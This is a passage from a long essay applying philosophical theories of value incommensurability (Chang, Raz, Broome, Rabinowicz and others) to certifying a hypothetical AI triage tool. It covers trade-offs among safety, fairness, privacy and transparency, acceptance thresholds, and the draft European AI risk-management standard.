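If one thing is better than another, it is better in some respect. One stick can be longer than another but have less mass, so it makes no sense to ask which is greater without specifying length or mass. Chang argues that comparisons of value work the same way, and calls the respect being compared the covering consideration. For an assessor, the covering consideration is how acceptable a configuration is for its intended purpose.

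The choice between A and B can depend on the tool's purpose. If a nurse sees every patient and the tool only offers a second opinion, B is favoured, because the nurse will catch some of the cases the tool misses and will need clear reasons to know when to overrule it. If the tool sorts patients alone on a busy night, A's lower number of missed cases matters more. Two assessors who disagree about A and B may be imagining different purposes, and they should agree on the purpose before arguing about value.

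A stated purpose also guards against ranking the requirements in the abstract. Chang points out that an emergency doctor who works 16 hours a day instead of 20, and spends some of the remaining time on good meals, has not misjudged the value of life, even though it seems obvious that human life matters more than the pleasure of a good meal. Similarly, safety may matter more than privacy in most choices, but that doesn't settle whether ten fewer missed patients justify a particular loss of privacy.

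However, stating the purpose doesn't determine how much each requirement counts. The standard "acceptable for emergency triage" makes safety, fairness, privacy and transparency all relevant to the comparison, but it doesn't specify how much of one would make up for a shortfall in another.

### When one requirement always wins

Some people use "incommensurable" to mean that one value always takes priority. The philosopher James Griffin distinguished two forms of this. One value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. Two values are discontinuous if enough of the first is worth more than any amount of the second, but smaller amounts of the first are not.

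Discontinuity between safety and privacy is more plausible than trumping. If safety trumped privacy, an assessor would have to prefer a tool that missed 19 patients to one that missed 20, even if the safer tool published every patient's record, and few people would accept that. Discontinuity allows an assessor to trade small amounts of safety and privacy for each other, while holding that no gain in privacy could make up for a very large number of missed patients.

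The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that neither trumping nor discontinuity implies that a common scale is missing. Suppose the first improvement in privacy is worth half a unit, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Their total value always stays below one unit, so a safety gain worth two units outweighs any number of them, even though both are measured on a single scale. Trumping and discontinuity also rank one side above the other, whereas incommensurability is symmetrical, so if A is incommensurable with B, then B is incommensurable with A.

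Regret is also poor evidence of incommensurability. A person who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate and still be sure they chose the better option. Griffin warns that people easily mistake this kind of irreplaceable loss for incomparability. An assessor who certifies A may regret losing B's clear records, but that does not show that A and B cannot be ranked.

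### The small-improvement argument

Even if neither A nor B is better, they need not be equally good. The usual argument for this uses a slightly improved version of one option. Joseph Raz applied it to a choice between careers in law and music, and Chang named it the small-improvement argument. Let A+ be a version of A that misses 19 urgent patients instead of 20, with the other three figures unchanged.

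| | Missed urgent cases per 10,000 | Fairness gap (points) | Attacker's advantage (points) | Decisions a reviewer can reconstruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 20 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
| **A+** | 19 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
| **B** | 30 | 3 | 4 | 95 |

The argument has three premises:

1. For emergency triage, A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

Suppose that A and B are equally good. Anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other, so A+ would be better than B. This contradicts premise 3, so A and B are not equally good. Since neither is better than the other, they are incommensurable.

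The second premise is secure, because A+ dominates A. The other two are judgments that an assessor could reject. An assessor might think that one patient in 10,000 matters enough to decide the comparison. The argument can then use a smaller improvement, such as 19.9 missed cases instead of 20. To reject every version, the assessor would have to believe that A and B are so exactly balanced that any improvement to A would make it better than B. That is possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for two designs with such different strengths.

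When two configurations A and B are incommensurable, a small improvement to either one leaves them unranked. Raz called this "the mark of incommensurability", a phrase that Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, treat as the start of the modern debate. If A and B were tied, a slight improvement to A would make it better than B. An assessor who records A and B as "equal" is therefore making a stronger claim than "neither is better".

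Most philosophers accept that cases like this are puzzling, but they disagree about what explains them.

### Ignorance of a ranking that exists

Perhaps one of A and B is better, and nobody has worked out which. Donald Regan defended this view in its most general form, holding that any two things are comparable in their goodness. The best support for the view is that people often can't tell whether a ranking doesn't exist or is just unknown. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, quotes a passage in which Chang herself raises the worry that, in hard cases, people can rationally judge only that they are uncertain. If so, nobody knows that premises 1 and 3 are true.

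The history of the word "incommensurable" gives this view some support. The Pythagoreans discovered that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal, and concluded that the two lengths had no common measure. But both lengths fall on the scale of real numbers. Safety and privacy might likewise share a scale that no one has found.

The main objection is that the triage figures are already exact, so anything the assessor doesn't know must be something else. It might be an ordinary fact that the assessor should look for, such as how many of the ten extra patients whom B misses would come to harm, or whether the hospital would use B's clearer records to correct its mistakes. But if the assessor learns all such facts and still can't rank A and B, defenders of a hidden ranking have to say that there is an exact rate of exchange that no test would reveal. Andersson and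 Herlitz deny that the problem is merely a lack of knowledge, since studying the options longer or asking experts doesn't settle comparisons such as duty to one's country against duty to one's mother. This appeal to experience doesn't prove that there is no ranking, but it shifts the burden of proof to those who believe there is one.

More recently, *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) defends universal comparability by arguing that all comparative expressions obey a common logic. If somebody invents the word "glof" and says that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, a listener can infer that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. The paper argues that this logic includes comparability: if two things can be assessed for some quality at all, then either one has more of it or they have it equally. On this view, it is contradictory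 to say that A and B are both acceptable to some degree, but that neither is more acceptable and they are not equally acceptable.

One argument against incommensurability uses the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. In certification, if configuration A is acceptable and configuration B is not, then A is better, so the two can't be incommensurable. Defenders of incommensurability must reject the principle or explain why the line between acceptable and unacceptable never separates two incommensurable configurations. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to this and other arguments and maintain that incomparability is possible.

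Certification offers a reason to doubt the principle. Suppose the rules allow at most 35 missed patients and an attacker's advantage of at most 5 points. One tool misses 34 patients and gives an attacker an advantage of 4.9 points. Another misses 10 and gives an advantage of 5.1. Only the first is acceptable under the rules, but it is far from obvious that it is better. Dorr and colleagues could answer that "acceptable" has changed its meaning from "good enough overall" to "within the limits". They do insist that a word keep one meaning throughout a comparison. For example, a seminar is neither longer nor shorter than Fifth Avenue, because "long" refers to time in one case and distance in the other.

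In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive further controversial conclusions from comparability, and admit that critics may treat those conclusions as reasons to reject it. Even if comparability holds, logic guarantees only that A and B have a ranking, without showing what it is, so the assessor would be no closer to choosing.

### Vagueness

Another explanation is that "more acceptable for emergency triage" is vague in the way that "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the question. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* traces the vagueness to the rates of exchange between different qualities. Baldness depends on the number, thickness and distribution of hairs, and the word's meaning doesn't fix exactly how many hairs make up for thinner ones.

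In the triage example, B misses ten more patients than A and is better on the other three requirements. Suppose that, under a reasonable understanding of "acceptable for emergency triage", B's three advantages together could be worth anything from 5 to 15 missed patients per 10,000.

- At a value of 5, A is better than B. At 15, B is better. It is therefore indeterminate which is better.
- B misses 11 more patients than A+. The values of 5 and 15 still give opposite answers, so the small improvement has settled nothing.
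- A version of A that missed only 10 patients would be clearly better than B, because B would miss 20 more and no reasonable value is that high.

Vagueness reproduces everything that made the small-improvement argument persuasive, while leaving better, worse and equal as the only relations. At each value within the range, one of the three holds between A and B. The argument fails because premises 1 and 3 are neither true nor false. Vagueness is also a familiar part of language, so Elson argues that anyone who wants to add a new kind of relation has to show why vagueness isn't enough.

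John Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for real incommensurability. He relied on his collapsing principle: if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then it is true that *x* is better than *y*. Suppose there are versions of A that miss 20, 19, 18 patients and so on. Those missing 16 or more are definitely incommensurable with B, and the version missing 15 is a borderline case, perhaps incommensurable with B and perhaps better. B is not better than the version missing 16, so it can't be better than the version missing 15. But it is not false that the version missing 15 is better than B. By the collapsing principle, it is then true that this version is better, so the case is not borderline after all. Incommensurability would therefore need a perfectly sharp boundary, which Broome found implausible. He concluded that there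 is vagueness but no incommensurability.

Erik Carlson's counterexample to the collapsing principle concerns two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are equal in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf is the better speaker. It may be unclear whether speaking well makes someone a better philosopher. Beth is definitely not better than Alf, but it isn't true that Alf is better. Similarly, in certification, if two tools have identical figures and one has a more pleasant screen, the screen doesn't make that tool worse, but it may be unclear whether it makes the tool more acceptable. Rabinowicz finds Carlson's examples convincing, though Broome doubts that it can be indeterminate whether a feature counts. Elson also rejects the principle, and defends the vagueness view without it.

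Chang objects that people can settle a vague case arbitrarily but seem to need reasons to decide whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. If the rules of a game require a player to put a borderline-bald man in one of two piles, the player may as well toss a coin. But two people who decide differently about the artists seem to have a real disagreement. Elson replies that this can't be right if both people accept that neither artist was more creative, because reasons of creativity for choosing Mozart would make him the more creative one.

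Elson's reply is strong against the claim that argument can continue after everyone agrees that a case has no answer. But assessors seldom reach that agreement in practice, because they are still arguing over whether the case has an answer. Elson also accepts that there may be practical reasons not to toss a coin when the stakes are high. A hospital's patients could fairly object to a coin toss, even if there were no better reason to choose A or B.

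### Rough equality and parity

Derek Parfit and Griffin proposed that two things can be roughly equal. In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The judges can't place the Novelist above or below the First Poet, but they can see that the Second Poet writes a little better than the First. The Second Poet need not be better than the Novelist, because comparisons between a poet and a novelist are less precise than comparisons between two poets. Similarly, an assessor can compare A with A+ exactly, since they differ only in missed cases, but can compare A with B only imprecisely. Parfit insisted that this imprecision doesn't come from vague words and would remain even if people knew all the facts.

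The main difficulty is that it remains unclear what rough equality is, if it is neither vagueness nor a relation of its own. The term can also mislead an assessor, because in ordinary speech "roughly equal" suggests a small, unimportant difference. But B misses 50% more patients than A and has records that are far easier to check, so whichever version the hospital uses, some people will be much worse off than they would be under the other.

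Chang's alternative is parity, a fourth positive relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Two things on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. The small-improvement argument shows at most that the usual three relations fail, so Chang needs a separate argument that the two things are comparable at all. This is the chaining argument. Applied to the triage tool, it runs as follows:

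1. Take a very bad version of A that misses 400 urgent patients. B dominates it, so the two are comparable.
2. Improve this version by one missed patient at a time. After 380 steps, it is identical to A.
3. A single small improvement of this kind can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one.
4. A and B are therefore comparable.
5. Since neither is better and they are not equally good, a fourth relation must hold between them.

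Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the sorites, a fallacy. In one version of the sorites, a person with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes someone rich, so a person with a million pounds is not rich. The reasoning fails because "rich" is vague, and "comparable with B" may be vague too. The version missing 400 patients is clearly comparable with B, A might be clearly incomparable with B, and there may be no exact point at which comparability ends. Chang argued that hard cases are not borderline cases, but Elson answers that the boundary between comparable and incomparable pairs could still be vague.

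The third step has another weakness. On Chang's view, the early versions of A are worse than B and the last is on a par with it, so somewhere along the chain small improvements turn "worse" into "on a par". If so, it is unclear why small improvements couldn't also make comparable items incomparable. The chaining argument therefore doesn't establish parity, although parity could still exist.

Parity may also fit the triage tool less well than it fits Chang's artists. Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, mention a reading on which rough equality applies to options that display the same qualities, and parity to options that display different ones. Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in different arts, whereas A and B are versions of one product, measured on the same four requirements, so on this reading A and B are closer to rough equality than to parity.

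### Incomparability and permissible preferences

Raz rejected the search for a further relation and held that two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The best argument for this is that nothing guarantees a complete ranking. People have learned to weigh safety against privacy in some situations, but those judgments may not extend to every combination that an engineer can build. Raz called this an incomplete definition of how the criteria contribute to value. Elson replies that such an incomplete definition is the same thing as a vague exchange rate, so Raz's main source of incomparability would be a form of vagueness.

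Raz also held that refusing certain comparisons can be part of valuing something. Someone who would put a price on a month away from their spouse may be unable to have that kind of relationship. Chang answers that people place friendship far above money, at least up to some amount, which is closer to discontinuity. If the two were incomparable, people would have to treat them symmetrically. Elizabeth Anderson argued that a comparison with no practical function is neither true nor false, and gave a complete ranking of works of art as an example. That argument has little force here, because certification gives the comparison of A and B a practical function.

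The most serious objection to incomparability is that it seems to rule out a justified choice, since no comparison would support choosing one option over the other. Raz replied that a person can have good reasons for each of two options without either set of reasons defeating the other. Hsieh (2007) argues that a choice between incomparable options can be justified, on grounds meant to satisfy those who think justification depends on comparison. Anyone who claims that every such choice is irrational therefore has to argue for that separately.

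Rabinowicz offers definitions that make room for both parity and incomparability. They explain value in terms of the preferences that a person may reasonably hold:

- One option is better than another if everyone is required to prefer it.
- Two options are equally good if everyone is required to be indifferent between them.
- Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either.
- Two options are incomparable if everyone is required neither to prefer one nor to be indifferent.

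A preference here is a disposition to choose one option over another. Someone who is indifferent chooses easily, because either option will do. But a person can also lack a preference without being indifferent, because they see reasons on both sides that they can't balance. If forced to choose, they do so without resolving the conflict.

Suppose that exactly three orderings of A, A+ and B are permissible:

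| | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most preferred** | A+ | B | A+ |
| **Next** | A | A+ | A and B, tied |
| **Least preferred** | B | A | |

A+ is above A in every ordering, so it is better. A is above B in one ordering and below it in another, so they are on a par, and the same is true of A+ and B. This matches the premises of the small-improvement argument without leaving parity undefined. Strict incomparability is much rarer, because it requires that nobody may prefer either option. Rabinowicz suggests tragic dilemmas as the most likely examples, such as a parent forced to choose which of two children will live.

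To apply the definitions, an assessor must know which preferences are permissible, but one who can't tell whether A is better than B may be just as unsure whether a reasonable person could prefer B. Also, if it is permissible to prefer either A or B, two competent assessors could choose differently without either making a mistake, and a supplier could fairly complain that the certification result depended on who did the assessment.

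### Does every choice reveal an exchange rate?

A practical person may object that the lack of a common scale makes no difference, because the assessor will certify A or B in the end. Certifying A would show that the assessor values B's three advantages less than avoiding ten missed patients. If every choice implies an exchange rate like this, the requirements seem to have a common scale after all.

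McCay's *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* argues that choices between very different values could be an obstacle to making AI systems safe. A reader objected that every action carries some probability of trading one value against another, so someone who took incommensurability seriously could never act. The reader added that nobody can be certain that two values are incommensurable, and that if only commensurability provides a reason to act, people should act as if the values were commensurable.

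A choice shows less than this objection assumes. An assessor who certifies A might value B's advantages at nine missed patients, two, or none. The assessor may also have had no value in mind, and tossed a coin or run out of time. If the same assessor later accepts another tool that misses 12 more patients than its rival in return for the same three advantages, no single rate fits both decisions. Even a perfectly consistent series of choices wouldn't show that the rate was correct, or that an assessor who used a different one had made a mistake.

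An assessor can still make decisions when options are incommensurable. If A and B are incommensurable but both are better than D, the assessor has a conclusive reason to reject D. The argument from uncertainty fails in the hardest cases. If the assessor thinks a hidden ranking might exist, and that it is as likely to favour A as B by the same margin, then that possibility gives no reason to choose either, though it does give a reason to look for evidence.

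A system that decides automatically must have some way of choosing. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that selecting one option from a Pareto frontier requires an implicit weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human judgment. Spizzirri also holds, following Isaiah Berlin, that fundamental values have no correct weights. There may be no single correct set of weights, but some weights are still wrong. For example, a rule for emergency triage would be unacceptable if it accepted a hundred more missed patients to gain a tenth of a point of privacy.

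### What more measurement can settle

If the ranking of A and B exists but nobody knows it, the assessor should gather evidence. The most useful evidence would be about outcomes, such as how many of the ten extra patients B misses come to harm, and how often reviewers who can follow a decision find a fault that the supplier then corrects. Measuring the attacker's advantage to another decimal place would be much less useful, because the assessor is uncertain about outcomes rather than about that figure. Universal comparability also supports gathering evidence, since it implies that there is always a ranking to find.

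If the difficulty is vagueness, the assessor needs a sharper criterion. Suppose the hospital specifies that the tool will sort patients without a nurse checking each decision, and that this makes it unreasonable to value B's advantages at more than nine missed patients. The range shrinks from 5–15 to 5–9. B misses ten more patients than A, so A is now better at every value in the range, and no new test of the tool was needed to show this. But the assessor needs to justify the sharper criterion without relying on the fact that it favours A, because an assessor could as easily have chosen one that favoured B.

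If A and B are roughly equal, on a par or incomparable, neither approach will rank them. Even an assessor who knew every relevant fact and had a perfectly clear criterion would find that neither version is better, so further tests would only delay the decision. The assessor can still require that a choice be maximal, meaning that no available alternative is better. Chang adds that people can settle a choice between options on a par by committing to one.

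Sahlgren and Laitinen show how these differences affect machine-learning systems that rank things, using the example of a recruitment tool that scores one candidate at 0.90 and another at 0.89. If every pair of candidates has an exact ranking, such a score could in principle be right. If some candidates are on a par, the tool should produce a partial ordering, which leaves those pairs unranked. They also discuss Hsieh's suggestion that some values are "clumpy", so that candidates within the same band count as equally good, much as two essays can both deserve the top grade. Similarly, software that gives each AI system an overall trustworthiness score would put either A or B ahead, and an assessor might mistake that order for a finding when it came only from the output format.

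Bands avoid that false precision but can hide real differences. If A and A+ fell into the same band, the assessor would treat them as equal, even though A+ misses one fewer patient and is no worse in any other way. An assessor who uses bands should therefore check for dominated configurations first.

Sahlgren and Laitinen also warn against giving up too early on resolving conflicts between measures of fairness. Some of these conflicts depend on present circumstances, such as differences between groups that could shrink over time. One measure might also turn out to be a better account of fairness as a whole than another. An assessor who treated the choice as a matter of commitment would then overlook the reasons for preferring that measure.

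An assessor usually can't tell in advance which account fits a hard case, but can ask the people who disagree what result would change their minds. If one of them says B would be preferable as long as fewer than two of the ten extra patients came to harm, the hospital can investigate how many would. If they are using "acceptable" differently, they can try to agree on a more precise criterion. If they agree on the facts and the criterion, and none of them can name a result that would change their mind, the assessor should stop testing.

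## Setting a minimum level for each requirement

To certify a product, an assessor usually has to establish only that it is good enough, meaning that it reaches a set minimum level on every requirement. In a driving test, for example, a candidate who parks perfectly still fails for running a red light. An assessor who can't rank A and B can therefore certify either one if both reach every minimum level.

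### Passing every threshold

Suppose the assessor sets four acceptance criteria for the triage tool before testing it: at most 35 missed urgent patients per 10,000, a gap of at most 5 points between the groups, an attacker's advantage of at most 6 points, and reasons that a reviewer can reconstruct for at least 50% of decisions.

| | Missed cases (at most 35) | Fairness gap (at most 5) | Attacker's advantage (at most 6) | Reconstructable decisions (at least 50%) | Result |
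|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 20 | 4 | 6 | 60 | Pass |
| **B** | 30 | 3 | 4 | 95 | Pass |
| **C** | 32 | **6** | 1 | 60 | Fail |
| **D** | 32 | **6** | 6 | **20** | Fail |
| **N** (no tool) | **40** | 5 | 0 | 90 | Fail |

*Figures in bold miss the level.*

C fails on fairness, although it has the best privacy figure of the four versions. D fails on fairness and transparency. The nurses' current practice would fail on safety, but the hospital does not need a certificate to continue it.

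The rule seems to need no common scale because the assessor never compares figures from different columns. The assessor compares 20 with 35 and 4 with 5, but never 20 with 4. The size of the differences within a column doesn't matter either. Squaring every safety figure would give A a score of 400 against a limit of 1,225, but the same configurations would pass, because squaring keeps positive numbers in the same order. It could, however, change which configuration has the best weighted total.

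The rule is also consistent with dominance, because any configuration that dominates a passing one is at least as good in every column and so passes too. But a dominated configuration can also pass if the levels are low enough. With a fairness limit of 6 points and a transparency level of 20%, D would pass, even though A dominates it. A configuration can therefore pass even when the supplier could have offered a better one.

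Minimum levels stop a strong result on one requirement from offsetting a weak result on another, but they don't prevent offsetting within a single requirement. The safety figure counts all missed urgent patients together, so a tool that misses many strokes and few heart attacks can have the same figure as one that misses some of each. The assessor could set a separate limit for strokes, but each extra limit gives a tool another way to fail. The assessor therefore also has to decide how finely to divide each requirement when setting levels.

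### The price of a limit

If only fairness mattered, the limit on the gap would be zero. People accept 5 points because a smaller gap would have drawbacks, such as more false alarms or the need to collect more sensitive data about patients. Whoever chose 5 had already traded fairness against other goods before the assessor saw any configurations.

Raising the limit from 5 to 6 points admits C, which gives an attacker an advantage of only 1 point, compared with 4 for B and 6 for A. The hospital can then accept one more point of unfairness in return for that privacy. The choice of limit matters more if C is the only version available. A limit of 5 then leaves the hospital with N, which misses 40 urgent patients per 10,000 instead of 32, but has a gap one point narrower, clearer records and slightly better privacy. The sacrifice a limit requires therefore depends on which configurations are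 available, and the person who sets it often doesn't know that yet.

At the limit, the implied exchange rate between requirements is extreme. No gain elsewhere can make up for exceeding the limit by a tenth of a point, and improvement beyond the required level earns no credit. A tool exactly at all four limits passes, while one that misses only 5 patients, gives an attacker no advantage and has perfect records fails if its gap is 5.1 points.

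Near misses are a bigger problem when the figures are estimates. With 250 urgent patients from the smaller group, the margin of error on A's 4-point gap is about 3 points, so the measured gap could easily exceed the 5-point limit. If the assessor requires the whole margin to lie below the limit, A would typically need about 2,000 urgent patients from the smaller group, and three times as many from the larger one, to pass. If the assessor looks only at the estimate, a tool with a true gap of 6 points will sometimes pass. The chance of failing at least one test also grows with the number of requirements. A tool with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 66% chance of passing all four. An acceptance criterion should therefore fix a rule for dealing with uncertainty at the same time as the level.

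There are good reasons to accept a rule this crude. Suppliers know in advance what they have to achieve, and they can't persuade the assessor to pass a gap of 5.1 points. Thresholds also protect people from being harmed for the benefit of others. C's better privacy benefits the people whose records trained the model, while its wider gap harms patients in the worse-served group. Those patients could reasonably object if the assessor let the privacy gain make up for the wider gap.

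### When no configuration reaches every level

Suppose the assessor instead requires that the system miss at most 25 patients and that a reviewer be able to reconstruct at least 90% of its decisions. A reaches the safety level, but only 60% of its decisions can be reconstructed. B and N reach the transparency level but miss 30 and 40 patients, respectively. C and D reach neither level. No configuration reaches both levels, although each level is reached by at least one.

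Two sensible ways of choosing levels would each rule out every version of the tool. An assessor could require the best figure that any version has achieved on each requirement, which gives 20 missed patients, a gap of 3 points, an advantage of 1 point and 95% reconstructable decisions. No version meets more than two of these levels. Alternatively, the assessor could require the tool to be no worse than the nurses on any requirement. B would meet three of those levels, but all four versions fail on privacy, because an attacker has some advantage against each version and none against N.

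Separate committees could easily produce such a set of levels. The committee drafting Europe's AI standards has different working groups for risk management, for bias, and for transparency and accuracy, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). If groups like these each set a level, somebody would have to check that one system could meet them all.

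When no version meets every minimum level, the assessor should first establish whether another design could. If the levels require exact equality on three fairness measures that can't all be equal, at least one level has to change, because no supplier can comply. But no theorem rules out a system that misses only 25 patients and lets 90% of its decisions be reconstructed, so in that case the assessor can either refuse all four versions and ask for a better one, or relax a level.

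If the assessor rejects B for missing 30 urgent patients per 10,000, the hospital keeps N, which misses 40, has a wider gap and has slightly less clear records. On the other hand, a certificate lets the supplier sell B everywhere, including to hospitals whose nurses miss fewer than 30. Suppliers also have less reason to look for a better design if they expect an assessor to relax any minimum level that nobody reaches.

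Whether to refuse B depends largely on how soon a better design would arrive. Suppose the supplier could reach both levels a year after a refusal. The hospital would miss 40 patients per 10,000 in that year and 25 in each later year, compared with 30 every year if it had adopted B and kept it. Counting only missed patients, refusal breaks even after three years. If no better design is likely within several years, refusal is much harder to defend. A certificate for B that expired after a year might be better than refusing B or certifying it indefinitely, since the hospital could use B while the supplier still had a reason to improve it.

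An assessor who relaxes a threshold has to make the comparison that the thresholds were supposed to avoid. Raising the safety limit from 25 to 30 admits B, and lowering the transparency level from 90% to 60% admits A, so choosing which threshold to relax means choosing between A and B. Picking the smaller change doesn't help, because the size of a change depends on the units. The safety limit would move by 5 and the transparency level by 30, but the safety limit would move by 50 if the assessor counted missed cases per 100,000 patients instead of per 10,000.

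A change in the tool's intended purpose can be a better reason to relax the level. If the supplier restricts B to hospitals where a nurse sees every patient, a limit of 30 may be justified for that use. The assessor should ask whether the same reason would have supported the new level before anyone saw the test results, and should apply the new level to every later applicant with the same intended use. If the law fixes the level, the assessor has no authority to relax it and must refuse.

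### Strict priority and "safety first"

"Safety first" can mean that safety has strict priority. The assessor then ranks configurations by safety alone and uses the next requirement only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, by first letter, then by second, and so on. If the order is safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, the ranking is A, B, C, D, N. C ranks above D because they tie on safety and fairness and C does better on privacy. If privacy comes first, N ranks first and the hospital keeps its nurses' current practice.

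Like thresholds, strict priority needs no common scale, and it can rank A above B when both pass the thresholds. But it sets no minimum, so it would rank one tool first even if every available tool were terrible.

Strict priority is open to the same objection as trumping. A version of B could miss 29.9 patients per 10,000 instead of 30, but have a gap of 15 points and leave a reviewer able to reconstruct only 5% of its decisions. Strict priority would rank this version above B because it misses one fewer patient per 100,000.

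More precise testing makes this worse. If two tools each miss 30 patients in a test of 10,000, the assessor chooses between them on fairness. In a test of a million, one might miss 2,997 and the other 3,004, and the assessor would choose the first regardless of fairness. Testing safety more carefully would therefore give the other three requirements less weight, although nothing about them had changed.

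Ignoring small differences in safety can make the assessor's ranking circular. Suppose transparency decides between two versions of a tool whenever they differ by fewer than 5 missed patients. One version misses 20 patients and 60% of its decisions can be reconstructed, another misses 24 and has 70%, and a third misses 28 and has 80%. The version missing 24 beats the one missing 20, because it is more transparent and the safety difference is too small to count. The version missing 28 beats the one missing 24 for the same reason. But the version missing 20 beats the one missing 28, because a difference of 8 does count. Whichever version the assessor picks, the rule ranks another above it. Grouping the safety figures into fixed bands, such as 20 to 24 and 25 to 29, removes the circle, but a difference of one missed patient can then decide between two versions on either side of a boundary.

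"Safety first" is easier to defend in more limited senses. It can mean testing safety before the other requirements. If a tool must meet every threshold to pass, the order of testing doesn't affect the result, so an assessor who starts with safety can stop early if the tool fails. It can also mean that no amount of privacy or transparency makes up for missing the safety minimum, which a threshold already ensures.

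An assessor might also give safety strict priority only among configurations that meet every minimum level, which would select A over B. A trivial safety gain could then outweigh a loss of at most 5 points of fairness, 6 points of privacy and 50 percentage points of transparency, since these are the distances from a perfect score to the minimum. This is much less risky than unlimited priority, but the assessor could still give up clear reasons for half of all decisions to save one patient in 100,000. The rule is reasonable if the levels are strict enough that everything above them is a minor benefit, or if the differences in safety are large. If the levels are loose and the differences in safety are small, the rule can still lead to large losses for trivial safety gains.

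### The draft European standard

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test against thresholds defined in advance but does not set the values of those thresholds. Neither does the draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, which CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, put out for comment in May 2026. The draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires a provider to "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

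The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from all kinds of AI systems, so a single set of numbers would make little sense. For example, a limit on missed urgent patients has no meaning for a credit-scoring system. But a provider can choose a bad level that is still "objective" in that any competent tester can check whether a tool meets it.

The draft standard from CEN and CENELEC has a clause on risk acceptability criteria, with separate processes for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. One annex covers interference with fundamental rights, including how to set acceptability criteria for it, and another covers objective evidence for the criteria. Both annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance and add no requirements.

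The introduction also requires the provider to take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the draft defines in terms of what people currently accept as good practice. This could stop a provider from setting a level far below what comparable products achieve. But the provider has to make the comparison with whole systems, because it may be impossible to build one product that matches the best result on every requirement.

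The draft has moved slowly. ETUC reported that its drafters finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission for review before the public enquiry. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, took comments from 10 May to 9 July. The German enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the entry for the draft from DIN, the German standards body. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, lists the draft as unpublished and gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

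Critics who want the standard to include levels may have to wait for a second edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure that allows an AI standard to skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If the enquiry vote is negative, the delay may be short. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, failed its first enquiry vote, which closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC still adopted the standard on 12 July, and it became applicable on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after its reference is published there. If prEN 18228 also took three months to go from adoption to publication, it would become applicable in the middle of 2027, several months before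 the Act's duties begin to apply to the uses in Annex III.

### Who should set the levels

The best argument for letting the provider set the minimum levels is that the provider knows the product. It knows whether a nurse will check the tool's decisions, which groups of patients the hospital serves and what current technology can achieve. It can also revise a level quickly when any of this changes.

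But the provider wants to sell the product, and may already know the test results when it writes the criteria. D fails under the levels in the table above, but its provider could make it pass by choosing limits of 35 missed patients, 6 points on fairness, 6 on privacy and 20% on transparency. Each limit would be checkable, and the provider could truthfully say that D met all its acceptance criteria. A hospital couldn't use that statement to compare products, because another provider's product may have met much stricter limits.

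Common levels in a standard would solve the problem of comparison. Standard-setters can draw on experts from many companies and revise a standard more easily than a parliament can revise a law. A horizontal standard such as prEN 18228 covers too many uses to set numerical levels, but a narrower standard for hospital triage could. It would also have to specify how to measure each figure, because a limit of 6 points on an attacker's advantage means little unless everyone tests with equally strong attacks.

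Standard-setters are less well placed to decide how large a gap between patient groups is tolerable. The EESC, the EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society, argues in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must remain technical tools that support legislation and must not regulate workers' rights. The same reasoning would keep limits on unequal treatment out of a privately drafted standard. There are also doubts about how openly standards are drafted, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows.

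Legislatures have the best claim to set minimum levels, because voters can remove legislators and the limits in law bind every supplier equally. They already set numerical limits for things like alcohol in drivers' blood. But laws change slowly, so a level that was demanding when adopted may be trivial to meet five years later, and a legislature can't write separate numbers for every use of AI. The European Commission could act faster by issuing common specifications, and the European Ombudsman has asked whether it would do so to replace deficient standards.

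For a triage tool, it would make sense for a legislature or public health authority to set the minimum levels for safety and fairness, because the patients who bear those risks have little choice about which tool the hospital uses. A standard could specify the tests and how to treat measurement error, and the provider could add stricter levels where its product or setting calls for them. As long as providers set all the levels themselves, an outside assessor should examine the levels as carefully as the results. In particular, the assessor should ask when the provider set them and which configurations it had already tested by then.

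## Judging whether the remaining risks are acceptable

A and B both reach the minimum levels for the triage tool, but A still sends 20 urgent patients in every 10,000 to the waiting room, and B sends 30. Both also reveal something about the people whose records they were trained on. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, somebody has to judge these residual risks acceptable, individually and together. Safety engineers, medical regulators and constitutional courts have made similar judgments for decades. Some of their rules require a common scale for the different risks, but others don't, often because the hardest comparison is left to someone else.

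### As low as reasonably practicable

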